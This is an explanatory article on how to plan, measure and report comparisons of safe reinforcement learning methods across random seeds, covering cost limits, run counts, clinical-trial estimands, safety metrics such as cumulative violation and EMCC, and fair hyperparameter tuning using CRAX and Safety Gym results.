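# Comparing safe reinforcement learning methods across random seeds: how to plan, run, analyse and report the comparison

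## What is being compared, and why runs of the same method differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, usually a simulation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and training changes the policy so that the total reward over an episode tends to rise. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights.

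Safe reinforcement learning measures unsafe behaviour, such as collisions or speeding, with a cost that is separate from the reward. A robot that earns reward for reaching a target may get there fastest by driving through obstacles. A designer can discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but then has to guess how much progress one collision is worth. Setting a limit on a separate cost avoids this guess. Researchers have proposed many methods for learning under such a limit, and they compare them by training each one several times on benchmark tasks and reporting the final reward and cost. The same method trained twice on the same task can finish with quite different reward and cost, so a gap between two methods in a table of results may come from the methods or from chance differences between their training runs.

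### Reward, cost and the cost limit

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a cost limit d, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less. The aim is to find the policy that solves

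maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where the sums run over the time steps t of an episode and E is the expected value, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. In this definition the constraint has to hold from every starting state.

The constraint limits the average cost, so a policy that has no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 25, because its expected cost is 20. Benchmark reports also depart slightly from the formula. Tomilin and colleagues report the undiscounted total cost per episode, averaged over 128 episodes, and count a policy as safe when that average is below 25. The undiscounted total gives a collision the same weight whenever it happens, whereas a discount factor of 0.99 would give a collision 500 steps into an episode less than a hundredth of the weight of one at the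 first step. The formula also requires the policy to meet the limit from every starting state, but averaging over episodes with random starts tests something closer to whether it meets the limit from a typical one.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released the Safety Gym benchmark at OpenAI in 2019. Ji and colleagues followed in 2023 with Safety-Gymnasium, which Tomilin and colleagues describe as the most widely used benchmark for safe continuous control. Tomilin and colleagues' own benchmark, CRAX, from 2026, runs the physics simulation on graphics processors and has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In Point Goal, for example, a small rolling robot earns reward for reaching goals in an arena and incurs cost for touching obstacles or entering hazard zones. In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk forward with certain feet off the ground, and it incurs cost at each time step when one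 of those feet touches the floor.

PPO-Lagrangian is a common baseline on these tasks. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an ordinary algorithm that ignores cost and improves the policy in small, limited steps. The Lagrangian version trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, where the multiplier λ rises while the measured cost exceeds d and falls when the cost is lower. In the CRAX tests, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on 96 per cent of the 24 combinations of task and level, but earned the highest reward among the safe methods on only two. Another method, P3O, earned the highest reward on eight and stayed within the limit on 71 per cent.

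### The method, the seed and the run

The comparison is between methods. A method is one implementation of an algorithm with fixed hyperparameters, which are the settings a person chooses before training, such as the size of the network. An algorithm's name alone does not identify a method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older relative of PPO, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. All three used policy networks of the same size. The final reward, averaged over five runs, was 1,939 for one implementation, 834 for another and 205 for the third.

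The seed is the number that starts a program's pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. The seed is not part of the method. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, defining an agent as an implementation and its hyperparameters and giving each execution of the agent a different seed. A run is one complete training of one method on one task from one seed, and it ends with one trained policy. The seed's value has no meaning of its own, and two methods that both start from seed 3 use the random sequence differently, so there is little reason to expect a seed that is lucky for one to be lucky for the other.

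Randomness enters a run at several points:

- The network starts from random weights.
- The environment draws starting positions and layouts at random. In CRAX's Walker Pathway, hazards lie at varying gaps and offsets along the route.
- The agent explores, either by sampling its actions from probabilities or by adding noise to them.
- The learning update works through small batches of experience in random order, and some methods draw those batches from a large store of earlier steps, the replay buffer.
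- Parallel hardware can add up numbers in a varying order, and the rounding errors then differ slightly even when the seed is the same.

None of these needs to be large to matter, because the policy generates the data it learns from. An agent that happens to reach a goal early collects more experience near goals and improves there, while one that runs into several obstacles may learn to keep still. PPO-Lagrangian adds another feedback loop, in which early collisions raise λ, a high λ makes the policy cautious, and a cautious policy collects data from a different part of the task.

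How much runs differ depends on the method and the task. From five runs each, Henderson and colleagues found an average reward of 5,037 for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) on HalfCheetah (95 per cent confidence interval 3,664 to 6,574) and 2,965 for TRPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot (2,854 to 3,076). In Tomilin and colleagues' results, with ten runs per method, the half-width of the interval was about 5 per cent of the average on Point Goal and about 30 per cent on Spider Lift. They attribute the wide intervals on the hardest tasks to occasional runs that never learn a useful policy. The scores also need not form a bell curve. When Mathieu and colleagues ran four well-known methods 30 times each on Hopper, each method's scores usually formed several clusters, so an average can fall between two clusters, at a score that a single run is unlikely to get.

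### Runs and evaluation episodes

After training, researchers freeze the policy and run it for several evaluation episodes. Reward and cost vary between episodes because the layouts are still random and the actions may be too. This variation comes from one trained policy, so it does not show what a second training run of the same method would have produced. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) therefore reduces each run to a single value, in its example the average reward over the last 100 evaluation episodes, and uses those values as the sample.

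A short calculation shows what happens if a researcher mixes the two up. Suppose that the averages of different runs spread around the method's true mean with standard deviation b, and that the episodes of any one policy spread around that policy's own average with standard deviation w. With N runs and M evaluation episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is

b²/N + w²/(N × M)

More evaluation episodes shrink only the right-hand term. CRAX uses N = 10 runs and M = 128 episodes per run. If we assume for illustration that b is 10 and w is 30 units of cost, the left-hand term is 10 and the right-hand term is 0.7, so the standard error of the average (the square root of the variance) is about 3.3. A researcher who pooled all 1,280 episodes as if they were independent would get a standard error of about 0.9 and report an interval nearly four times too narrow. A thousand more episodes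 per policy would barely reduce the true standard error, whereas ten more runs would halve the variance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, also warns that the spread that matters when planning a study is that of one configuration's score across independent runs.

### Ten runs split in two

The argument over how many runs a comparison needs goes back largely to one small experiment by Henderson and colleagues. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical hyperparameters, changing only the seed. Then they split the runs at random into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve (reward against training time). The curves were far enough apart to look like two different methods, one clearly better than the other. They reported t = −9.09, p = 0.0016 for the difference, where t is the gap between the two group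 averages divided by an estimate of its random error, and p is the probability of a gap at least that large if there is no true difference.

It is not clear how they computed these figures. Their caption describes an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution". This cannot have been an ordinary t-test on ten final scores, five against five, because a t of −9.09 would then give a p-value of about 0.00002, far below the 0.0016 they report. Perhaps they ran a test at each point along the learning curves and averaged the t values and the p-values separately. The caption is consistent with this but does not confirm it.

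However the test was run, a tiny p-value here is a false alarm, because all ten runs came from one method and there was no true difference to find. Henderson and colleagues wrote that varying the seed is enough to create "statistically different distributions", but strictly they drew two samples from the same distribution. If they did test along the whole curve, the many tests add little to a single test at the end, because a run that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so even the most lopsided division has a probability of 1 in 126, or about 0.008, in a random split.

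The experiment shows that two averages of five runs can differ greatly when only the seed changes, and many papers at the time based their claims on averages of five runs or fewer. It does not show how often this happens. The main text presents the HalfCheetah case as the one where the curves separate most, so it is a selected example. The paper's supplement repeats the exercise with TRPO and DDPG on two environments.

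A year later, Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms on HalfCheetah with five runs each. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031. A bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the observed scores many times, put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points of reward and so excluded zero. Both analyses found a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the two algorithms had the same true performance. Chance alone could explain this error, since a threshold of 0.05 produces a false positive in about one in twenty comparisons of equally good algorithms, even when every assumption of the test holds.

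Small samples also hide differences. Henderson and colleagues compared the algorithms ACKTR and DDPG on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and found that ACKTR's average reward was 44 per cent higher. With five runs of each, p was 0.334, so the gap could have reflected a large real difference or chance.

### How many runs papers report

Henderson and colleagues also listed the number of runs in seven earlier papers. Four used three or five runs. One gave a range of three to nine, so it is an exception to the later statement by Colas and colleagues that every paper in the review used five seeds or fewer. The other two reported only their best runs, the top five in one and the top two or three in the other. Readers can learn little about how a method performs on an ordinary run from an average of its best few runs, especially when the total number is not stated.

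Five years later, practice had changed little. Mathieu and colleagues reviewed the deep reinforcement learning papers in the 2022 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Eighteen used tasks built on MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind HalfCheetah and Hopper. Of those eighteen, eleven had three to five runs per method and only three had more than ten.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed the kinds of experiment in reinforcement learning papers at another large conference of the same year, NeurIPS 2022. Of the 144 papers whose main contribution was not theoretical, 131 (91 per cent) compared two or more methods on benchmarks, and 51 included experiments designed to find out how an algorithm works. The survey shows how much of the field's evidence consists of benchmark comparisons, but it did not include run counts, so its results cannot be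 used to check the figures from the other conference. On run counts, Jordan and colleagues say only that highly cited papers commonly use one, three or five seeds per method and task, which their simulations suggest is far too few.

A search found no more recent count of runs per method, and no count from any year that covers only safe reinforcement learning. The number varies among individual papers from 2026. CRAX and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) each have ten runs per method. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, the original main results each come from one run with seed 0, and the additional experiments use two seeds. Three papers are too few to show a trend, so whether safe reinforcement learning as a whole does better than the 2022 figures is an open question.

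### The clinical trial as a model

Medical researchers have long worked with outcomes that vary from patient to patient, studies too expensive to make very large, and investigators who hope for a particular answer. They have developed rules for specifying the outcome in advance, including every enrolled patient in the analysis, and keeping false positives rare. Many of these rules also apply to benchmarks once the parts of a medical study are matched to the parts of a benchmark comparison.

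| Clinical trial | Benchmark comparison | What the match rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | Method | Every member of a group has the same treatment; every run of a method has the same code and hyperparameters |
| Participant | Run | This is the independent unit, and the sample size is the number of units |
| Repeated measurements of one participant | Evaluation episodes of one trained policy | They sharpen the reading for one unit and add no new units |
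| Endpoint | Outcome, such as final reward or final cost | Each unit contributes one value |
| Dropout | Failed run, such as a crash or a training that breaks down | Leaving these out can flatter the method |

The table has no row for random assignment because runs do not need it. Trial researchers randomly assign people to treatments so that the healthier ones do not end up mostly in one group. A run does not exist until a method and a seed produce it, and a fresh seed already makes it a random draw from the runs that method could produce. The comparison can still be unfair, for instance if researchers tune their own method for weeks but take the rival's settings from an old paper.

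Unreported repeats are a much bigger problem for benchmarks than for clinical trials, where hospitals, ethics committees and the patients themselves would know if someone enrolled a second set of patients. In CRAX, a full PPO run of 500 million steps on the task Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes on one graphics processor. A researcher can train twenty policies in an afternoon and publish the best five, or change the seeds until the favoured method wins, and the paper will look the same as an honest one. Short run times help honest researchers too. Tomilin and colleagues finished their whole evaluation of hundreds of runs in two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that the same work on Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year.

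Given the code, the seed and the same software and hardware, an outsider could in principle repeat a training run exactly and check that it ends where the paper claims. In practice the replay is often only approximate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a routine that sets the seeds of Python, NumPy and PyTorch separately and can switch on PyTorch's deterministic mode, with a comment that this may slow training and may miss some operations. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* expressly does not claim bit-for-bit determinism for its runs, because the computation is distributed and the environments run asynchronously. Even an exact replay only confirms that a reported run took place and does not increase the sample size.

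The last difference is that a simulated collision injures nobody. Researchers stop a medical trial early when a treatment turns out to be harmful or plainly superior, because continuing would hurt the participants. Participants may also withdraw at any time, and the researchers then usually lose the later measurements. The main reason to stop a simulated run early is the price of computing. If a run fails, its logs and last saved policy usually remain on disk, so missing results are much harder to excuse than they are in medicine. This difference largely disappears once training moves to a physical robot that shares a room with people, because a collision can then injure someone.

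## Choosing the outcomes: what counts as safe and what counts as better

Ten runs of a method produce ten trained policies, each with its own average reward and cost. A comparison has to reduce these numbers to a few summary measures, and the choice of measures can determine which method ranks higher. In the invented example below, the cost limit d is 25, and each row shows the average episodic cost and reward of one final policy from method A and one from method B. Each method's runs are sorted separately from lowest cost to highest, so the two runs in a row are not paired.

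| A: cost | A: reward | B: cost | B: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 31 | 21 | 27 |
| 14 | 30 | 22 | 28 |
| 15 | 32 | 22 | 26 |
| 16 | 29 | 23 | 29 |
| 17 | 33 | 23 | 27 |
| 18 | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| 19 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| 20 | 28 | 24 | 26 |
| 41 | 36 | 24 | 27 |
| 68 | 40 | 24 | 28 |

The mean cost is 24.0 for A and 23.1 for B, so both methods meet the limit on average. A also earns more reward, 32.0 against 27.6. But two of A's ten policies exceed the limit, one of them by a wide margin, while all ten of B's stay within it. A's inventor could accurately report that A earns 16 per cent more reward and meets the limit on average, and B's inventor could just as accurately report that B produced a safe policy every time while A failed in one run out of five.

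### One primary outcome

Clinical researchers deal with this problem by naming a primary outcome before the trial begins, the one measurement on which the main claim will rest. E9, a statistical guideline agreed by drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), recommends that a trial generally have one primary outcome. *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024) repeats this advice and adds that one is enough where people generally agree on what a change in it would demonstrate. Researchers also list secondary outcomes in advance and report them whatever the results. These help explain the main finding but cannot replace it if it is disappointing.

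Safe reinforcement learning has no such general agreement, because reward and cost both matter. Researchers can make a safety measure primary and reward secondary, or combine the two by a rule fixed in advance, which a later section covers. A safety measure should never be the only outcome, because a policy can often avoid cost by doing nothing useful. On the hardest level of CRAX's Spider Lift, five of the methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested stayed far below the cost limit, but none averaged a reward above 0.1, compared with 15.6 for unconstrained PPO.

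Which safety measure should come first depends on how the method will be used. A team that trains once and installs whatever policy results needs to know how often a run ends safely, and B is better for that team. If a team can instead train ten policies, test them all and install the best one, it should compare the methods' best safe runs. A's earns 33 at a cost of 17, and B's earns 30 at a cost of 24, so this team should prefer A.

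If training takes place on a physical robot, the damage done during training may matter more than the final policy. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on the number of falls during training. In its simulations, with ten seeds per robot, ordinary PPO fell about 255 times as often as the paper's method on HalfCheetah, 43 times as often on the four-legged Ant and 21 times as often on a model of the Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot. The method needs a separate recovery controller, which takes over when the robot strays too far from an upright position, and the comparison assumes that someone has already built one.

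### The estimand

A named outcome can still be ambiguous. "Final cost" doesn't specify which episodes to measure, or how to treat a run that never yields a final policy because its network weights overflow halfway through training. Tomilin and colleagues describe their reported costs in the main text as averages over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but in an appendix as sums from the training rollouts, the episodes from which the agent learns. The two can differ because the policy keeps changing during training.

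ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), removes this kind of ambiguity with the estimand, a precise description of the effect that a trial should estimate. An estimand specifies the treatments, the patient population, the variable recorded for each patient, and a summary for the whole population, such as a difference between two averages. Researchers write down the estimand before they design the trial, then choose a method of calculation (the estimator), which produces a number (the estimate).

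It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and either change what a measurement means or prevent it from existing. Examples are a patient switching to another drug or dying. ICH lists five strategies for these events, and the table shows how each one applies to a run that breaks down and leaves no final policy.

| Strategy | Value used in a trial | Applied to a run that breaks down |
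|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The value actually measured, whether or not the event happened | Impossible, because there is no final policy to measure |
| Hypothetical | The value the patient would have had without the event | A guess at the cost the run would have reached |
| Composite variable | The event becomes part of the outcome, for example as a failure | The run counts as not safe |
| While on treatment | Values from before the event | The cost at the last measurement before the breakdown |
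| Principal stratum | Only patients in whom the event would, or would not, occur | Only runs that would survive under either method |

For a claim about final policies, the composite strategy fits best, because a run that breaks down has failed to give the user a safe policy, whatever its cost was before the breakdown. Using the last measurement instead might make the method look safer than it is, since an agent that has barely started to move may not have hit anything yet. The principal stratum strategy makes little sense here, because each run belongs to one method from the start and could not have used the other.

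Researchers sometimes drop the broken runs, which is like analysing only the patients who survived a clinical trial. ICH considers it inappropriate to judge a life-saving treatment only by an average among surviving patients, and warns against comparing groups selected by what happened to them after treatment began.

An estimand for comparing A and B on one task could read as follows:

- **Treatments:** methods A and B, each with fixed code and hyperparameters, trained for 500 million steps with a cost limit of 25.
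- **Population:** all the runs that each method could produce on this task from a fresh seed.
- **Variable:** Y, which is 1 if the final policy's average undiscounted cost over 128 evaluation episodes is at most 25, and 0 otherwise.
- **Intercurrent events:** if training breaks down numerically, Y is 0. If the method restarts or intervenes by a rule of its own, the run continues and its final value counts.
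- **Summary:** the difference between the two methods' probabilities of a safe run,

θ = P(Y = 1 under B) − P(Y = 1 under A)

In the invented data, the estimate of θ is 10/10 − 8/10 = 0.2. Because each method has only ten runs, the true θ could be quite different from this estimate. A later section shows how to put an interval around it.

The clause about interventions matters for methods like the one that Daneshmand and colleagues propose. They assume that the recovery controller stays active after training, so the treatment is the learned policy together with the controller, and testing the policy alone would evaluate a different treatment. ICH separates intercurrent events, which belong in the estimand, from missing data, which researchers wanted but failed to collect. A run lost to a power cut, unlike one lost to a numerical breakdown, is missing data, and researchers can usually repeat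 it.

### Measuring the final policies

Let Cᵢ be the average episodic cost of run i's final policy, and N the number of runs. The most common safety outcome is the final mean cost:

mean cost = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ

The mean is a sensible measure of total harm if someone will use all the policies equally often. Its weakness is that cautious runs offset dangerous ones. A's eight safe runs average 16.4, which brings the overall mean under 25 despite the other two runs' costs of 41 and 68.

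Each Cᵢ is an average, so a rare but very costly episode may barely change it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced Safety Gym, mentions two kinds of constraint that deal with bad episodes directly. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a stated level. The other kind limits conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst episodes, such as the worst 5 per cent. Researchers can also compute this probability and the conditional value at risk from the evaluation episodes of a method trained with a constraint on average cost.

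The length of an episode affects the mean too. CRAX applies the same limit of 25 to Reacher Reach, with 200 steps per episode, and to Point Push, with 2,000, so the permitted average cost per step is ten times higher in Reacher Reach. For several of the robots, an episode also ends when the robot falls. A robot that falls at once has little time to accumulate cost and may look safe. In Walker Pathway, Tomilin and colleagues add a penalty for falling to the cost, which is in effect a composite strategy within the episode. Their cost formula for Humanoid Height, in which a humanoid robot has to move forward under a low ceiling, has no such penalty.

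The safe-run share counts runs instead of averaging their costs:

safe-run share = (1/N) Σ 1[Cᵢ ≤ d]

where 1[Cᵢ ≤ d] is 1 if run i is within the limit and 0 otherwise. It is 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B. Cautious runs can no longer cancel dangerous ones, but the share does not show how far the unsafe runs went over. A would still score 0.8 if its two worst costs were 26 and 27.

It also depends heavily on small differences near the limit, where many safe methods are designed to finish. PPO-Lagrangian's changing penalty, for example, pushes cost towards d from either side. In CRAX's Point Goal at Level 1, the easiest level, the average costs of five constrained methods lay between 24.8 and 25.2. One of them was FOCOPS, which limits how far each update may move the policy. FOCOPS had the highest reward of the five, 37.2, but its average cost was 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian therefore won with a reward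 of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, even though a difference of 0.2 in cost is almost no evidence that one method is safer.

Measurement error causes the same problem for single runs. Suppose that a policy's true average cost is 24 and that its episodes have a standard deviation of 30, as in the earlier illustration. An average over 128 episodes then has a standard error of about 2.7 and will exceed the limit of 25 about 35 per cent of the time. With 1,280 episodes, this falls to about 12 per cent. Extra evaluation episodes are therefore worth running for this outcome, because they make each run's classification more reliable. All of B's costs are within four units of the limit, so its perfect score could be partly due to luck.

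CRAX averages the cost over the runs on each task and reports, in its "Safe%" column, the percentage of tasks on which this average is below 25. The column is easy to misread as the percentage of runs that were safe, but a method could have two or three unsafe runs in ten on every task and still score 100 per cent.

For users who fear a single disaster, the natural measure is the worst run:

worst run = max Cᵢ

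The worst run's value is 68 for A and 24 for B. This measures how bad the worst failure was, but not how common such failures are, and it tends to rise as researchers train more runs. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, the chance of at least one such run is 41 per cent with five runs, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. A method tested with more runs will therefore tend to look worse. The worst run is comparable only between methods with equal numbers of runs, and it works better as a secondary outcome than as a primary one.

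Average excess combines the frequency of violations with their size. Ray and colleagues use a version of it, in which they divide each run's excess by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

normalised violation = max(0, Cᵢ − d) / max(ε, C_PPO − d)

Here C_PPO is PPO's average cost, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The excess is calculated for each run before averaging. In the invented example, this gives an average excess of (16 + 43)/10 = 5.9 for A and 0 for B. Averaging the costs first would give both methods a score of 0.

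### Measuring safety during training

All these measures ignore what happened before the final policy existed, which matters when training takes place on a physical robot. The plainest measure is total training cost, the sum of c over all K steps of training:

total cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K

Longer training runs usually have a higher total cost, so totals from runs of different lengths are hard to compare. Ray and colleagues use the cost rate, ρ = total cost / K, where K is the number of training steps. They proposed three measures for Safety Gym: the average total reward per episode, the average total cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training. The first two describe the policy at a given point in training, whereas the cost rate includes the costs incurred while reaching it.

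Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the cost rate was a debatable choice but gave several reasons for it, including that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step and that the rate relates simply to the limit. If episodes last T steps on average, the average training episode met the limit d when the cost rate ρ satisfies ρ × T ≤ d. One weakness is that the rate favours long training, because many safe steps later can dilute a dangerous start. Another is that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, although Ray and colleagues regard the unstable run as clearly less desirable.

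Their own results, from three seeds on each of 18 tasks, show that measuring only the final policy can miss much of the cost incurred during training. They scaled every measure so that unconstrained PPO scored 1. PPO-Lagrangian ended with a violation of only 0.026, close to meeting the limit, but its cost rate over training was 0.245. Its reward was also about a quarter of PPO's.

Tomilin and colleagues use a different measure, cumulative violation, which counts only the cost above the limit. Let C(t) be the average episodic cost after t steps of training, and let training run from T₀ to T₁. Then

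CumViol = 1 / (d (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

The integral adds up the excess during training. Dividing by the length of training gives the average excess, and dividing that by d expresses it as a fraction of the limit. Suppose d = 25 and the cost per episode is 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards. The excess is 50 for a fifth of the time, or 10 on average, so the cumulative violation is 10/25 = 0.4. A run with a steady cost of 31 has the same average cost, and therefore the same cost rate if the episodes are equally long, but its cumulative violation is only 0.24.

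Cumulative violation ignores cost within the limit. On Point Goal, where an episode has 1,000 steps, a run of 500 million steps that stayed exactly at the limit would accumulate 12.5 million units of cost and score zero, the same as a run that never touched an obstacle. Ray and colleagues objected to excess-only measures for this reason, arguing that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. Their argument is persuasive when every unit of cost is a real harm, such as a broken part. Counting only the excess makes more sense when the limit marks a level of wear that the owner has accepted. Cumulative violation is also undefined when the limit is zero, because its formula divides by the limit, d.

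The CRAX results show that a method can learn faster but be less safe during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured learning speed by reward efficiency, the average reward over the whole of training divided by the best final reward any constrained method in the comparison achieved on that task. They measured both speed and safety for four methods on the Level 1 tasks, with ten runs each. P3O, which increases a penalty on cost while the limit is exceeded, had the highest average efficiency, 0.59. PPO-Lagrangian had 0.51, and PPO-PID, a variant designed to stop the penalty from overshooting, had 0.48. P3O learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks.

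Tomilin and colleagues report that P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. They also report that no method ever exceeded the limit on two of those tasks, so P3O can have been strictly the worst on at most five. On Humanoid Velocity, where the robot has to run without breaking a speed limit, P3O's average excess over the cost limit of 25 was itself more than 25. Its final cost was 19.3, so a table of final results would list it as safe. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID also exceeded the cost limit during training on this task and met it at the end. FOCOPS never exceeded it but barely learned to run, with a final reward of 228 against PPO-Lagrangian's 2,443.

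None of these averages shows how unsafe steps cluster in time. Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) measures this directly. For each episode τ, let L(τ) be the length of the longest unbroken stretch of steps with a cost above zero. Then

EMCC = E[ L(τ) ]

the average of L over episodes. If each unsafe step costs 1, an episode with 20 separate one-step contacts and an episode with one contact lasting 20 steps both cost 20, but L is 1 in one and 20 in the other. The longer contact may be the more dangerous, for instance if a robot is leaning on a person. EMCC takes no account of how severe each step is, or of how many shorter stretches the episode contains. It also depends on the simulator's clock. In CRAX a step lasts 0.008 seconds for the Point robot and 0.05 seconds for the Spider, so 20 steps are 0.16 seconds for one and a full second for the other. Comparisons between robots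 need the stretch in seconds.

A different approach counts successes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses the safe goal count, the number of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal and met every constraint:

safe goal count = Σ 1[episode i reaches the goal and Cⱼ(τᵢ) ≤ bⱼ for every j]

where Cⱼ(τᵢ) is the cost of type j in episode i and bⱼ is the limit for that type. An idle agent scores nothing, which removes the problem of policies that are safe because they do not move. The count stays comparable when the environment changes and a safe route becomes longer, while the total reward may shift. But it leaves out the failures. An agent with 1,000 safe successes and 5,000 collisions has the same count as one with 1,000 safe successes and none, so the number of unsafe episodes should appear beside it.

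### Checking that the limit matters

A safety outcome can separate methods only on tasks where exceeding the cost limit would earn more reward. At Level 1, unconstrained PPO ended with an average cost of 20.2 on Humanoid Height and 15.0 on Walker Pathway. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the limit of 25 is not binding on these two tasks and that the methods differ there only in reward. Their detailed results show that PPO also stayed below 25 on Walker Pathway at Level 2, with a cost of 21.8. Staying within the limit on these tasks is therefore little evidence that a method can obey a constraint.

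PPO's result does not hold for every kind of method. Tomilin and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic (SAC), an unconstrained algorithm that learns from stored experience, on four Level 1 tasks, and it exceeded the limit on all four, including Humanoid Height. SAC evidently found behaviour that PPO did not, so the limit does restrict a method built on SAC. Walker Pathway was not among the four tasks.

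Researchers can check this before the main comparison by training an unconstrained version of each method on a few separate seeds. If none of these versions exceeds the limit, researchers can choose a stricter limit or leave the task out of the safety claim. A stricter limit also affects reward. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased reward.

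The limit has to be final before the main runs begin, because changing it afterwards can reverse the result. If someone lowered d from 25 to 20 after seeing the invented data, A would still have eight safe runs and B would have none.

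## Tuning every method fairly and keeping the test seeds apart

Researchers also have to settle each method's hyperparameters before the main runs begin. An algorithm such as PPO-Lagrangian has about a dozen to set, including the size of each learning step and the speed at which the penalty λ changes. Tuning means training with different values and keeping those that work best. If researchers try fifty combinations for their own algorithm and one for its rival, their own will probably look better even when the two are equally good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a comparison measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality.

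Inventors spend months learning which settings suit their own algorithm and rarely give the baselines the same attention. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) call this the designer's curse in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments. In one of their examples, the task is to land a simulated spacecraft. A public implementation of the well-known algorithm DQN, with settings tuned for a different task, looks much worse than a supposedly new algorithm, but DQN improves greatly once they retune it.

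Papers on safe methods differ in how they tune the methods they compare. *SB-TRPO* (2025) ran its baselines with the defaults of a public library, SafePO, and changed only the cost limit, which it set to 0. It searched lightly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the new method's setting, then used 0.75 on every task. Using one value throughout limits how much the search could have helped, but the baselines' defaults may not suit a cost limit of zero.

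In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) studied safeguards that replace an unsafe action with a safe one before the robot carries it out. They tuned only the training without safeguards and reused those settings for the safeguarded training. This put their own methods at a disadvantage, which makes any success of the safeguards more convincing but failures harder to interpret. For example, one modified safeguard still left one run in ten stuck on a pendulum task, and Walter and colleagues suspected that a coefficient was too small but had no time to test this.

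### The CRAX sweep

Tomilin and colleagues took most of their settings from a PPO implementation tuned for unconstrained walking and running tasks. They then varied one setting at a time, with three seeds each, on three Level 1 tasks. PPO's clip parameter, which limits how far one update can change the policy, had a large effect. The table shows reward on Point Push after 300 million steps, with cost in brackets.

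| Method | Clip 0.3 (default) | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 74.7 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 (25.2) | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 66.7 (25.4) | 82.1 (25.9) |

FOCOPS has no clip parameter and earned 50.3 with its default settings, so it beat all three methods at clip 0.3 and lost to all three at 0.1. Its best result within the limit in any sweep was 71.2, after 500 million steps and with one of its own settings changed. The main comparison kept the clip at 0.3, and FOCOPS came first on this task with 64.3, against 47.7 for P3O and 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. The effect of the clip is unlikely to be luck, because all three methods improved by about 50 points and the middle value gave results in between.

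Giving every method the same value of a shared setting does not ensure a fair comparison, because the value may suit some methods better than others. The entropy coefficient, for example, sets how strongly a policy is rewarded for keeping its actions random. On Point Push, raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 increased the reward of the three PPO-based methods to between 70 and 75 but cut FOCOPS's reward from 50.3 to 29.3. The reference method, unconstrained PPO, also needs tuning, because it is meant to show how much reward is available when safety is ignored. In the main comparison it earned 64.5, less than PPO-Lagrangian earned within the safety limit with a clip value of 0.1.

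Cost changed much less than reward. On Point Goal and Point Push, the average costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed between 23 and 27 in all but two settings, both for PPO-PID. On Reacher Reach, a few settings gave costs further over the limit, and P3O's cost reached 49.8 with one learning rate.

The sweep does not show the best performance any of these methods can reach. The best clip value was the lowest one tested, and Patterson and colleagues advise widening the range whenever the best value is at its edge. Three seeds are also too few to detect small differences. On Reacher Reach, P3O with its default settings scored 31.4 in the 500-million-step sweep and 98.6 in the main comparison, which used ten seeds and the same length of training. All five methods in both sets of results scored higher in the main comparison, so something besides the seeds may have differed.

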